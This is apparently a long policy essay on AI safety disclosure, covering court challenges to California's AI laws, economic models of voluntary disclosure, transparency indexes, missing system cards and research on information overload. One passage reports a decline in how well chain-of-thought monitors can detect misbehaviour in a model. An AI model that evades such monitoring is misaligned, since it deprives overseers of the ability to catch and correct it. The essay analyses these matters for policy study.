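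The last test comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who advertises contingency fees can be required to say whether clients who lose will owe court costs. For decades, courts usually applied this lenient test to rules requiring businesses to disclose facts. Then in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk, as they do about the risks of AI.

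In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a state law on social media. The law required large platforms to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. A lower court had upheld this under Zauderer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held for the panel that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company convey its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Being useful to customers did not make the reports commercial speech, he reasoned, because customers might also want to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, and a law compelling the company to reveal those would not regulate commercial speech. The reporting requirement failed strict scrutiny because California could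 have informed consumers in less intrusive ways, such as by having platforms disclose whether they moderate a category without defining it.

Perault infers that courts would strike down many AI mandates for the same reason, since a developer that must predict future risks or bias is also expressing a view. He describes the ruling a little too broadly. X had not challenged the requirement to post its terms of service on appeal, and the panel left open whether a state may require platforms to describe how they enforce those terms. Perault also cites a Ninth Circuit decision on reports about risks to children, which held that the First Amendment limits mandatory disclosures even when they are made only to the government. So a state cannot avoid the problem simply by keeping reports confidential.

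### xAI's suit against California

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Besides the free-speech claim, it argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a model had learned from certain medical data. But he declined to use the Zauderer test, which the Supreme Court has seldom applied outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, though not a likelihood.

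xAI, by now renamed SpaceXAI, appealed. It wants strict scrutiny, and warns that if any information about a product counts as commercial speech, a state could make Rolex explain its prices. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the opposite position, that laws promoting accurate information about products deserve a relaxed standard of review. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish remains in force, and the appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

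The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, may matter more for safety disclosure than for training-data disclosure. A divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not constitutionally require them to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk-report requirement failed because companies would have to predict an uncertain future and make value judgments on a contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed.

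By that reasoning, a summary of training data looks fairly safe from legal challenge, because it reports facts about a company's own product. A catastrophic-risk assessment under SB 53 is more open to challenge, since it is partly a prediction. California could answer that the results of tests already run are facts, and that each developer writes its own framework. The second answer may not help much, because California made a similar argument in the social media case, that platforms only had to report their existing policies, and it did not persuade the court.

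If a court did apply strict scrutiny to SB 53, California would probably have to show that developers would not disclose enough on their own. The panel in the climate case counted encouraging voluntary disclosure among the less restrictive alternatives that the state should have used.

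## The case that more disclosure does little for its readers

Supporters and opponents of disclosure laws disagree about who should decide what developers publish, but most assume that the information helps its readers. A third group, mainly from consumer and securities law, doubts this. Much of its argument applies to voluntary documents as well as mandatory ones.

In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Simon added that readers bear most of the cost of information, and he suggested that his friends count their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. If a long system card takes four hours to read, a thousand readers spend 4,000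 hours on it, or about two years of one person's work.

Simon also told a story about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and other officials could read that many more dispatches. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, pairs this story with a remark by Martin Shubik, who spoke in the same session. Shubik thought that full accounts do not protect the average stockholder, and that "one can easily swindle the unwary" with financial details and footnotes they don't understand.

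### How a disclosure mandate fails

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, turned this kind of doubt into a general attack on disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), a working paper that a law review published the following year. They examine laws that make an expert party give standard information to an inexpert one who faces a decision, such as whether to take out a mortgage, have surgery or answer questions at a police station. They argue that such laws work only if legislators, disclosers and readers each do several difficult things, and that all three rarely manage it.

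Disclosure laws usually start with a scandal that legislators have to respond to. Requiring disclosure costs the treasury almost nothing, leaves prices and products alone, and offends few people. Companies seldom fight it hard, because they fear stricter rules. In 1968 the US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. Legislators also tend to require too much disclosure, since they can always imagine a reader whom one more fact would help.

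The discloser then has to work out what the law requires. American doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. The listed side effects of aspirin include heartburn, hepatitis and a ruptured intestine, and it is hard to say which a doctor should mention. A discloser that would rather not inform anyone has an easier job, because it can meet the letter of the law and do no more. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen doctors' behaviour. More often they described the payments as rewards for better care.

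Many readers ignore disclosures. About 6,600 American colleges must publish yearly figures on campus crime. When colleges had to hand out printed copies, a woman who visited the dormitories on delivery day found "trash cans full of them". A student who kept the report could easily misread it, because it gives total crimes rather than rates, and a college that encourages victims to come forward looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. Readers can also misunderstand a single word. European guidelines call a side effect "common" if it occurs in 1% to 10% of people who take the drug, but patients in one study took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%.

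Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that even short, clear disclosures would fail, because legislators consider each one separately while readers have to deal with all of them. To illustrate this, they invent a conscientious man called Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the label on his vitamins to the terms of his daughter's soccer league. The reading takes so long that when he sits down to watch a football game, it is already in the third quarter.

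When a disclosure fails, legislators tend to conclude that it should have contained different or more information. Decades of mandatory loan disclosures did not prevent the American subprime mortgage disaster, and Congress responded in 2008 partly by requiring lenders to disclose a new, more inclusive interest figure three days before the deal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that belief in disclosure seems impossible to falsify, because its supporters can always blame the previous form for the failure.

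Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The earlier paper is more careful and allows that simple information sometimes works, citing the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants must post in their windows. The grades seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to clean up. Unlike readers of a system card, diners need only one letter and choose restaurants often enough to get some practice.

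The evidence about patients and borrowers applies only weakly to AI safety documents, which are written largely for specialists. Most people whom a dangerous model might harm also have no choice to make about it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claims about legislators and disclosers apply better. The thin summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under California's training-data law look a lot like compliance in form only. State requirements have also grown as they spread, with New York adding an ownership statement and Illinois an audit, though no failure of the California law prompted either. But the audit gives readers a check on the other documents, not just more to read.

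### Investors and their analysts

American securities law relies heavily on disclosure. Companies publish detailed reports, and investors decide for themselves what to buy. In *Blinded by the Light*, Troy Paredes (2003) objects that regulators have paid far more attention to what companies disclose than to how anyone uses it. Paredes was then a law professor and later joined the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules.

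He builds on another of Simon's ideas, that people facing a complicated task settle for a good enough answer. As information piles up, they switch to easier but less accurate shortcuts. An investor who carefully weighs ten facts about a company may therefore choose better than one who skims fifty. In 1976 the Supreme Court declined to treat a fact as legally important merely because a shareholder might find it so, partly because it feared that managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

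Paredes thinks professional analysts can handle more information than amateurs but still have a limit. They may not notice when they reach it, because extra information tends to make people more confident even as their judgement gets worse. But he called his proposals tentative and wanted more research first. He wrote that nobody knew how overloaded investors really were, and that a regulator could leave them worse off by deleting the wrong items.

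A former SEC chair, two other commissioners and members of Congress nonetheless cited overload as a reason to rethink the disclosure rules, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017). Paredes himself still called disclosure powerful in The Regulatory Review's *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (2015), but complained that company filings had become too long and repetitive.

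### Seeing an AI system without understanding it

A reader with unlimited time may still learn little from disclosures about AI. In their 2018 article on algorithms, *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford distinguished being able to look inside a system from understanding how it behaves. Neither gives the observer any power to change the system. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open model, but looking at those billions of numbers does not show why the model refused a particular request.

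*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* applies similar doubts to laws on training data and names three fallacies, which it calls gaps. The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. For example, an author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. California's law only requires the developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, which a large model's datasets nearly always do. No current law gives her a way to ask about her particular book.

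The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring companies to disclose information and being able to make them tell the truth. People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, so the paper looks at the record of real ones. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's training-data law names no agency to enforce it, and the unfair competition law that would probably apply has a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. Outsiders also can't verify most of the required statements by questioning the finished model.

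Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, which the paper calls the impact gap. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. A customer who understands a training-data summary may have no better alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies may also respond to disclosure rules in unintended ways. After the United States began requiring labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, which does little to help people with sesame allergies. Companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it.

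Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report that argued for transparency, co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues criticise how legislators have written these laws but still want disclosure. Their paper also deals only with training data. SB 53 has much stronger penalties, but someone still has to discover that a company's account of its tests is false.

### Unread, misjudged or used as a substitute

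Critics of disclosure often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is that nobody reads the documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey that supports this for American hospitals. It found that fewer than 1% of patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. An unread document wastes the discloser's money but doesn't damage anyone's judgement.

Paredes makes a different claim, that people who do read disclosures may make worse decisions as a result. That cannot happen to a student who threw the crime report away, so showing that people ignore documents does not prove overload. The remedies also differ, because a document that nobody reads may only need a different audience, while one that confuses its readers needs to be cut or rearranged. Experiments can test whether extra information makes people's judgments worse.

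The claim that disclosure displaces stronger rules is about legislators and courts, so it could be true even if everyone read every page. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that legislators who have passed a disclosure law will consider the job done. Disclosure may also make courts less likely to intervene. An American court can strike out an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a company that disclosed the term on the required form can argue that it hid nothing.

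For AI, the evidence that disclosure displaces stricter regulation is mixed. California's SB 53 did not displace the stricter SB 1047, which had already failed, although it may have reduced the pressure to try again. The federal draft of June 2026 fits the critics' account much better, because it offered disclosure and audits in exchange for a pause on state regulation.

### What the sceptics would do instead

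Ben-Shahar and Schneider decline to offer a single replacement for mandated disclosure because they think legislators' fondness for one solution caused the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they tell policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and then what would help. In an earlier paper, they argue that people mostly want advice rather than data, so ratings by experts or other customers may serve them better than forms. They also suggest that the law can set a sensible default that people are free to reject, or make sellers offer one basic product that is easy to compare. They think some choices turn out badly so often that legislators should consider banning them.

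Most of these measures help the person making a choice, so they do little for bystanders. A ban, such as a rule against releasing any model that fails a particular test, comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. But AI testing is still immature, and a government would need a lot of information from developers to choose the test. Such a rule might reduce what developers have to disclose to the public, but probably not what they have to disclose to the regulator.

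*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends that legislators tie each disclosure to a clear goal, have companies report in a common format on one website, and fund a single agency to enforce the rules. It also recommends that they design the rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the disclosures to everyone else.

The main reply to the sceptics is that disclosure can help people who don't read it, because others will. William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, made this argument when Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933. He accepted that an ordinary investor could not absorb a company's filing, but expected that others could and would. In a stock market, those readers' trades move the price, which protects investors who never opened the filing.

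Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that the few people who read disclosures protect everyone else. If there were enough demanding readers, they argue, companies would satisfy them without a law. Companies can also offer better terms only to those who read. The cable company Comcast let customers keep their right to sue if they opted out of arbitration within 30 days, which helped only those who had read the small print. Consumer watchdogs often rely on their own product tests, so mandatory disclosures may add little to what they know.

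These objections are weaker for AI. Testing a released model does not reveal to an outside evaluator what happened inside the company before release, and a developer cannot limit the harm from a catastrophe to people who haven't read its safety framework. But AI safety has no equivalent of a share price, which passes experts' judgements on to everyone else. An expert who spots a problem in a system card has to persuade a regulator, a customer or the developer to act. Examples from mortgages and restaurants cannot establish whether this happens often enough to justify the documents, because that depends on who uses them and what happens as a result.

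## Would developers reveal bad news without being made to?

If customers assumed the worst whenever a developer said nothing about safety, there would be little need for a disclosure law. Any developer whose results were better than that would publish them. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the argument in 1981, and other economists soon found conditions under which it fails.

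### Why silence should not last

The argument assumes that developers know how safe their models are and can prove it to outsiders for free. It also assumes that developers can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this and pay less for a model they believe to be less safe.

Suppose many developers each sell one model, and the models' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers pay whatever score they expect, so a model they expect to score 0.7 sells for 0.7. At first nobody publishes results, so buyers expect the average, 0.5, and pay every developer that. A developer whose model scores 0.8 could earn 0.3 more by publishing its results, so it does, and so does every other developer above 0.5. Buyers can then infer that the silent developers score between 0 and 0.5, and they pay them 0.25. This gives developers between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish, after which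 buyers pay the remaining silent developers only 0.125. The process repeats until every developer scoring above zero has a reason to publish.

Honesty plays no part in this. A developer that scores 0.1 publishes an embarrassing result because buyers would otherwise assume zero.

### Costs and missing evidence

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, which might be an auditor's fee, a lawsuit or the help it gives to competitors. Call the cost c, and let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, it gets the average score of the silent group, which runs from 0 to t and so averages t/2. Setting the two equal gives

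t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, every developer below 0.2 stays silent. Buyers still judge the silent group correctly on average, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

The cost matters more when buyers care less about safety, for instance because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose buyers pay only a fraction w of the safety score. The condition becomes wt − c = wt/2, so t = 2c/w. If the cost is still 0.1, 40% of developers stay silent when w is 1/2, and no developer finds it worthwhile to publish when w is 1/5.

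Ronald Dye (1985), and then Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988), studied a different problem, in which publishing is free again but a share q of developers has no evidence to show. These developers may never have run the tests, and they cannot prove that they have no evidence. Buyers can no longer assume the worst of a silent developer, because it may not have tested its model, and untested models would score 0.5 on average. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that has no result.

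The silent group now contains the untested share q, averaging 1/2, and the developers hiding a score below t. The second group makes up (1 − q)t of the market and averages t/2. A developer is indifferent when the average of the whole silent group equals its own score:

[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t] = t.

This simplifies to (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is t = √q/(1 + √q). If a quarter of developers have no evidence, the cutoff is 1/3. A third of the informed developers, who make up a quarter of all developers, also stay silent. In total, half of all developers are silent, and half of those are withholding evidence.

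In this example, if a share q of developers have no evidence, the share that stays silent is √q, so even a few untested developers can allow many others to hide bad results. If only 1% have no evidence, 10% stay silent, and nine out of ten of those are hiding a bad result.

### Companies that publish bad news anyway

Both of these models predict a sharp line, with no bad news at all from companies below it. Real companies do not behave like that. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain this by supposing that each company's cost of disclosure varies and that outsiders cannot observe it. If P is the price buyers pay a silent company and x is the company's true value, then P has to satisfy

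P = E[x | x < P + c],

which means that buyers pay the average value of the companies that prefer silence at that price. The older models are special cases. If c is always zero, everything unravels. A fixed positive c gives the model with a disclosure cost. If c is zero for some companies and infinite for the rest, the second group might as well have no evidence.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether managers of American companies issued an earnings forecast. Their estimates imply that managers were only slightly more likely to issue a forecast when the news was good. Companies whose earnings later matched analysts' expectations had issued one about 34% of the time, compared with 38% for companies that beat expectations by one standard deviation and 30% for those that fell short by as much. The estimated cost of disclosing varies so widely that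 in about a third of cases disclosure would have brought a net benefit, for example by avoiding a lawsuit over keeping quiet.

They also show that companies may publish even when doing so is costly. If a silent company could be hiding something terrible, buyers may offer it so little that publishing is worth the cost. This would apply to AI, whose worst cases are catastrophic, only if buyers lowered their price for a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people.

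### Do people distrust silence enough?

The argument so far depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas with perfect unraveling nearly all of them would have disclosed. Many receivers were too trusting when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more.

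In the earlier example, suppose disclosure is free but buyers trust silent developers enough to pay 0.3 for their models. Every developer whose model is worth less than 0.3 then stays silent. Those models are worth 0.15 on average, so buyers overpay by an average of 0.15. They would pay less next time if they noticed, but they seldom find out what the missing safety test would have shown. They therefore get little of the feedback that made receivers in the laboratory more sceptical.

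American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the 1990s, when the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory for most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressing labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, which is roughly what the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts. But the unlabeled dressings varied a lot in fat content, and shoppers could not tell which had more. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell by roughly 5%.

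The labels put shoppers off, so shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Cost is a poor explanation for the missing labels, because a company can measure fat cheaply and shoppers can believe the number. Voluntary disclosure therefore separated good products from the rest but not bad products from terrible ones, and the second distinction matters more for AI safety.

### What AI companies volunteer

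*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the longest-running measure of what developers choose to publish, though it covers much more than safety, including training data and energy use. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall is smaller than it looks. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several of them harder to meet. Four companies were also new to the Index and averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

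Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025.

The 2024 edition is also evidence against the theory, but for a different reason. When the researchers asked companies to fill in reports that year, each published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of it was harmless. Several companies, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. They had presumably been silent because nobody had pressed them, not because they had something to hide. A customer who assumed the worst about every gap would often have been wrong, which makes it harder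 to punish the silent companies that do have something to hide.

The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that buys a model may have compliance staff who send the supplier questions and choose another if they get no answers. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is unlikely to do this. The researchers did not test whether this explains the high scores, but it fits the theory, since businesses are more likely than consumers to penalize silence.

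No 2026 edition of the Index seems to have been published yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest in mid-October. A narrower scorecard from August, *Silent Updates* (2026), rates what companies disclose about changes to a model after release. Nine providers averaged 44.4% of the possible points, with OpenAI first on 62.2% and Meta last. OpenAI had come second-to-last in the Index among the six companies scored every year, so how open a company looks can depend on what the researchers ask about.

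### Late and missing system cards

System cards are a better test, because that is where developers would report a dangerous result. In 2025 and 2026, several major developers released models without one and gave different reasons.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet. On 2 April it told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that its safety report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had still not published the report a week later. Google also did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had seen the model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing its system card. A late card is less serious than a missing one, but customers adopt a new model in its first weeks. Until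 the card appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is slow to write it or has not finished testing the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*, although it outperformed some of the company's existing models at programming. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI was choosing which models its own disclosure practice covered.

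xAI went further. Nolan (2025) reported that it launched Grok 4 that July without a system card and seemed to have skipped the process altogether. The company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details.

OpenAI has also relied on the results of one version of a model to cover another. It released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a colleague pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), where "SOTA" means state of the art. They had discovered a similar gap after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of a cheaper model. It scored surprisingly well, and they could find no published safety results to compare with theirs.

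Readers then told them that the Pro versions are probably the same underlying model, set to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. OpenAI had said in its GPT-5 system card that results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for Pro, so it had not repeated most of the tests. It did repeat the biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the ordinary version was close to the company's danger threshold and the extra attempts could raise Pro's score. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and his colleague thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, partly because OpenAI filters dangerous requests, but they complained that outsiders could not check.

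By then SB 53 was in force. Its reporting duty covers substantially modified frontier models as well as new ones, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer could argue that letting a model make more attempts does not modify it, and the statute does not settle the point.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has since accused OpenAI twice of breaking that law. The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which did have a system card. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread its safety framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In September, the group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety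 law with latest model releases*). If that is correct, OpenAI did not publish the documents on time despite a legal duty to do so.

Chinese companies publish far less. China's binding rules mostly govern applications, and do not require developers to assess or report risks based on a model's capabilities. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result of their own, and only nine of those had it by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately. They also averaged about 95 releases each, so most were probably not flagship models, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. But it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a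 frontier text model with public tests for all three main dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control).

### Bad news that developers did publish

OpenAI appears to have disclosed some bad news voluntarily. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026 OpenAI reported a notable decline in how well this works for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). California's law does not name this test, so OpenAI could probably have left the result out. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also publish results on this subject, but Anthropic defines its measures differently, which makes it hard to tell whose models are easier to monitor.

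Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also showed that the models had got worse in some safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It argues that Anthropic's card understated how serious its own models' declines were, and notes that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. So a company can report a bad result and still soften it or leave out related facts.

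OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed the break-ins of July 2026 themselves. But the victims were real organisations that could have gone public first, so this is weaker evidence that the companies would disclose something only they knew.

These cases fit the model with random costs better than they fit the older models. Developers seem to have varied reasons to publish bad news, such as scientific norms, their staff's expectations or the fear that someone else will reveal it. But counting the bad news they publish doesn't show how much they withhold. Researchers studying earnings could look up what each silent company later earned, but there is no such public record for a developer's unpublished safety tests.

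### Where the theory fails for AI

Cost is probably the least important obstacle to disclosing safety results. Once a company has run a test, writing up the result costs little compared with training the model. Google said it had completed its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro while the report was still missing. Training data is different because disclosing it can reveal trade secrets and invite copyright suits, so companies' secrecy about it fits the economic model with a disclosure cost.

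Verification is a bigger problem. Unraveling depends on evidence that a careless developer cannot imitate, like a measured fat content. The Index found that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If readers cannot tell a rigorous test from a weak one, a careful developer gains little by publishing. The law can help even where it does not require disclosure. SB 53's penalty for false statements gives readers more reason to believe what large developers volunteer about catastrophic risk.

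The most serious failure is that customers do not seem to respond to missing safety information. Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models without timely safety documents, and journalists and campaigners complained, but there is little sign that customers left. No one seems to have measured the effect on sales, so this judgement rests on the companies' behaviour. It fits the example when w is small, because customers mainly want a capable model. Better evidence or cheaper reporting would do little to change this.

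Developers can more easily withhold bad news when readers doubt whether they ran the tests, even if those readers are experts who care about the results. In Dye's model, a fixed share of companies have no evidence, but an AI developer can choose to have none. If it suspects that a test will go badly, it can skip the test and truthfully say that it has no result to report. A law that required developers to publish the results they have, but not to run tests, would give them another reason to skip the tests.

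This last problem is also the easiest to fix. When OpenAI released an earlier Pro model without a system card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that if the company had skipped the full assessment, "they should just say that". A rule could require a developer to state, for each risk in its safety framework, whether it tested the version it is releasing. This would add a few lines to a system card, and a developer hiding a bad result would have to lie to make it look as if it had never run the test.

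## Does more information make readers judge worse?

The sceptics fear that readers judge worse as disclosures accumulate. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested this idea for more than fifty years, mostly on shoppers, auditors and investors.

### The inverted U

Researchers usually draw information overload as an upside-down U. A reader's judgement improves with the first few facts, reaches a peak, and then gets worse with each further fact. According to Paredes, in many studies the peak falls somewhere between five and ten attributes per choice.

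The inverted-U curve comes from a 1965 war game in which Streufert and Schroder gave groups different amounts of information for planning an island invasion and counted how many of their decisions built on one another. As the amount of information increased, the count rose and then fell. Groups of abstract thinkers linked more decisions than groups of concrete thinkers, but both peaked at the same amount of information. Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, point out that linked decisions are not necessarily good ones. A group could link many decisions that were all based on useless reports.

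A made-up example shows why the quality of decisions might follow a similar curve. Suppose a reader sees the most useful fact first, and the nth fact improves her judgement by 12/n points. Each fact also distracts her from the others, which lowers her judgement by 2 points. The first fact then brings a net gain of 10 points and the third a net gain of 2. The sixth makes no difference, and every fact after it makes her judgement worse. If she has more time, so that the loss from each fact is only 1 point, the first eleven facts help. If the facts are irrelevant, even the first makes her judgement worse. So there may be no single number of facts that people can handle.

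The economists David Grether and Louis Wilde and the lawyer Alan Schwartz argued in 1986 that information never overloads people, because they cope by simplifying. A shopper given too many details might compare products on price alone. Paredes also considers such shortcuts sensible, but he counts the resulting loss of accuracy as overload. Researchers can test for this loss by giving people different amounts of information and comparing how well they choose.

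### Choosing a detergent

In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) asked people to choose a laundry detergent from four, eight or twelve brands, with two, four or six items of information about each. The participants had already described what they wanted in a detergent, so the researchers could work out which brand suited each person best. With more information, people felt more satisfied and less confused but made poorer choices. In a paper subtitled *Replication and Extension*, Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) reported that a larger study of 192 housewives tended to confirm the result.

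J. Edward Russo reanalyzed the detergent data that year and reached the opposite conclusion in *More Information Is Better*. Jacoby and his colleagues had measured information by multiplying the number of brands by the number of items about each, so four brands with six items each counted the same as twelve brands with two items each. But someone who guesses will pick the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of twelve only 8% of the time. Adding brands therefore makes people's choices look worse even if the information doesn't confuse them. Once Russo separated the number of brands from the amount of information about each and allowed for guessing, more information per brand was associated with better choices.

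Disclosure laws add facts about each product without changing the number of products, so Russo's reading is more relevant to them. Jacoby published a reply in 1975, but he took a milder view in *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984), writing that shoppers can be overloaded but generally aren't, because they stop looking long before that point.

Six items is very few, so that result does not rule out overload with more. In 1982 Naresh Malhotra asked people to choose between descriptions of houses. He found signs of overload when they had ten or more houses to choose from, or fifteen or more attributes for each house.

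### Auditors, lenders and analysts

Specialists are the people most likely to read a system card closely, so experiments on accounting tasks are a better comparison than experiments on shopping. In *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, Chewning and Harrell (1990) gave participants different numbers of facts about companies and asked them to judge how close each company was to financial distress. They counted a fact as used if it had a statistically significant effect on a participant's judgements. Some participants used more facts whenever they received more. Others, without realising it, used fewer when the number available rose from six to eight. At eight facts, this second group also judged less consistently and agreed less with one another.

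This experiment is often cited as evidence that overload makes decisions worse, but it could not show that directly. To tell which facts people used, Chewning and Harrell needed facts that varied independently, and the figures of real companies move together. They therefore invented the companies, so there were no actual bankruptcies or survivals to check people's judgments against. They measured consistency and agreement instead of accuracy. These are reasonable substitutes, though people can also agree on a wrong answer.

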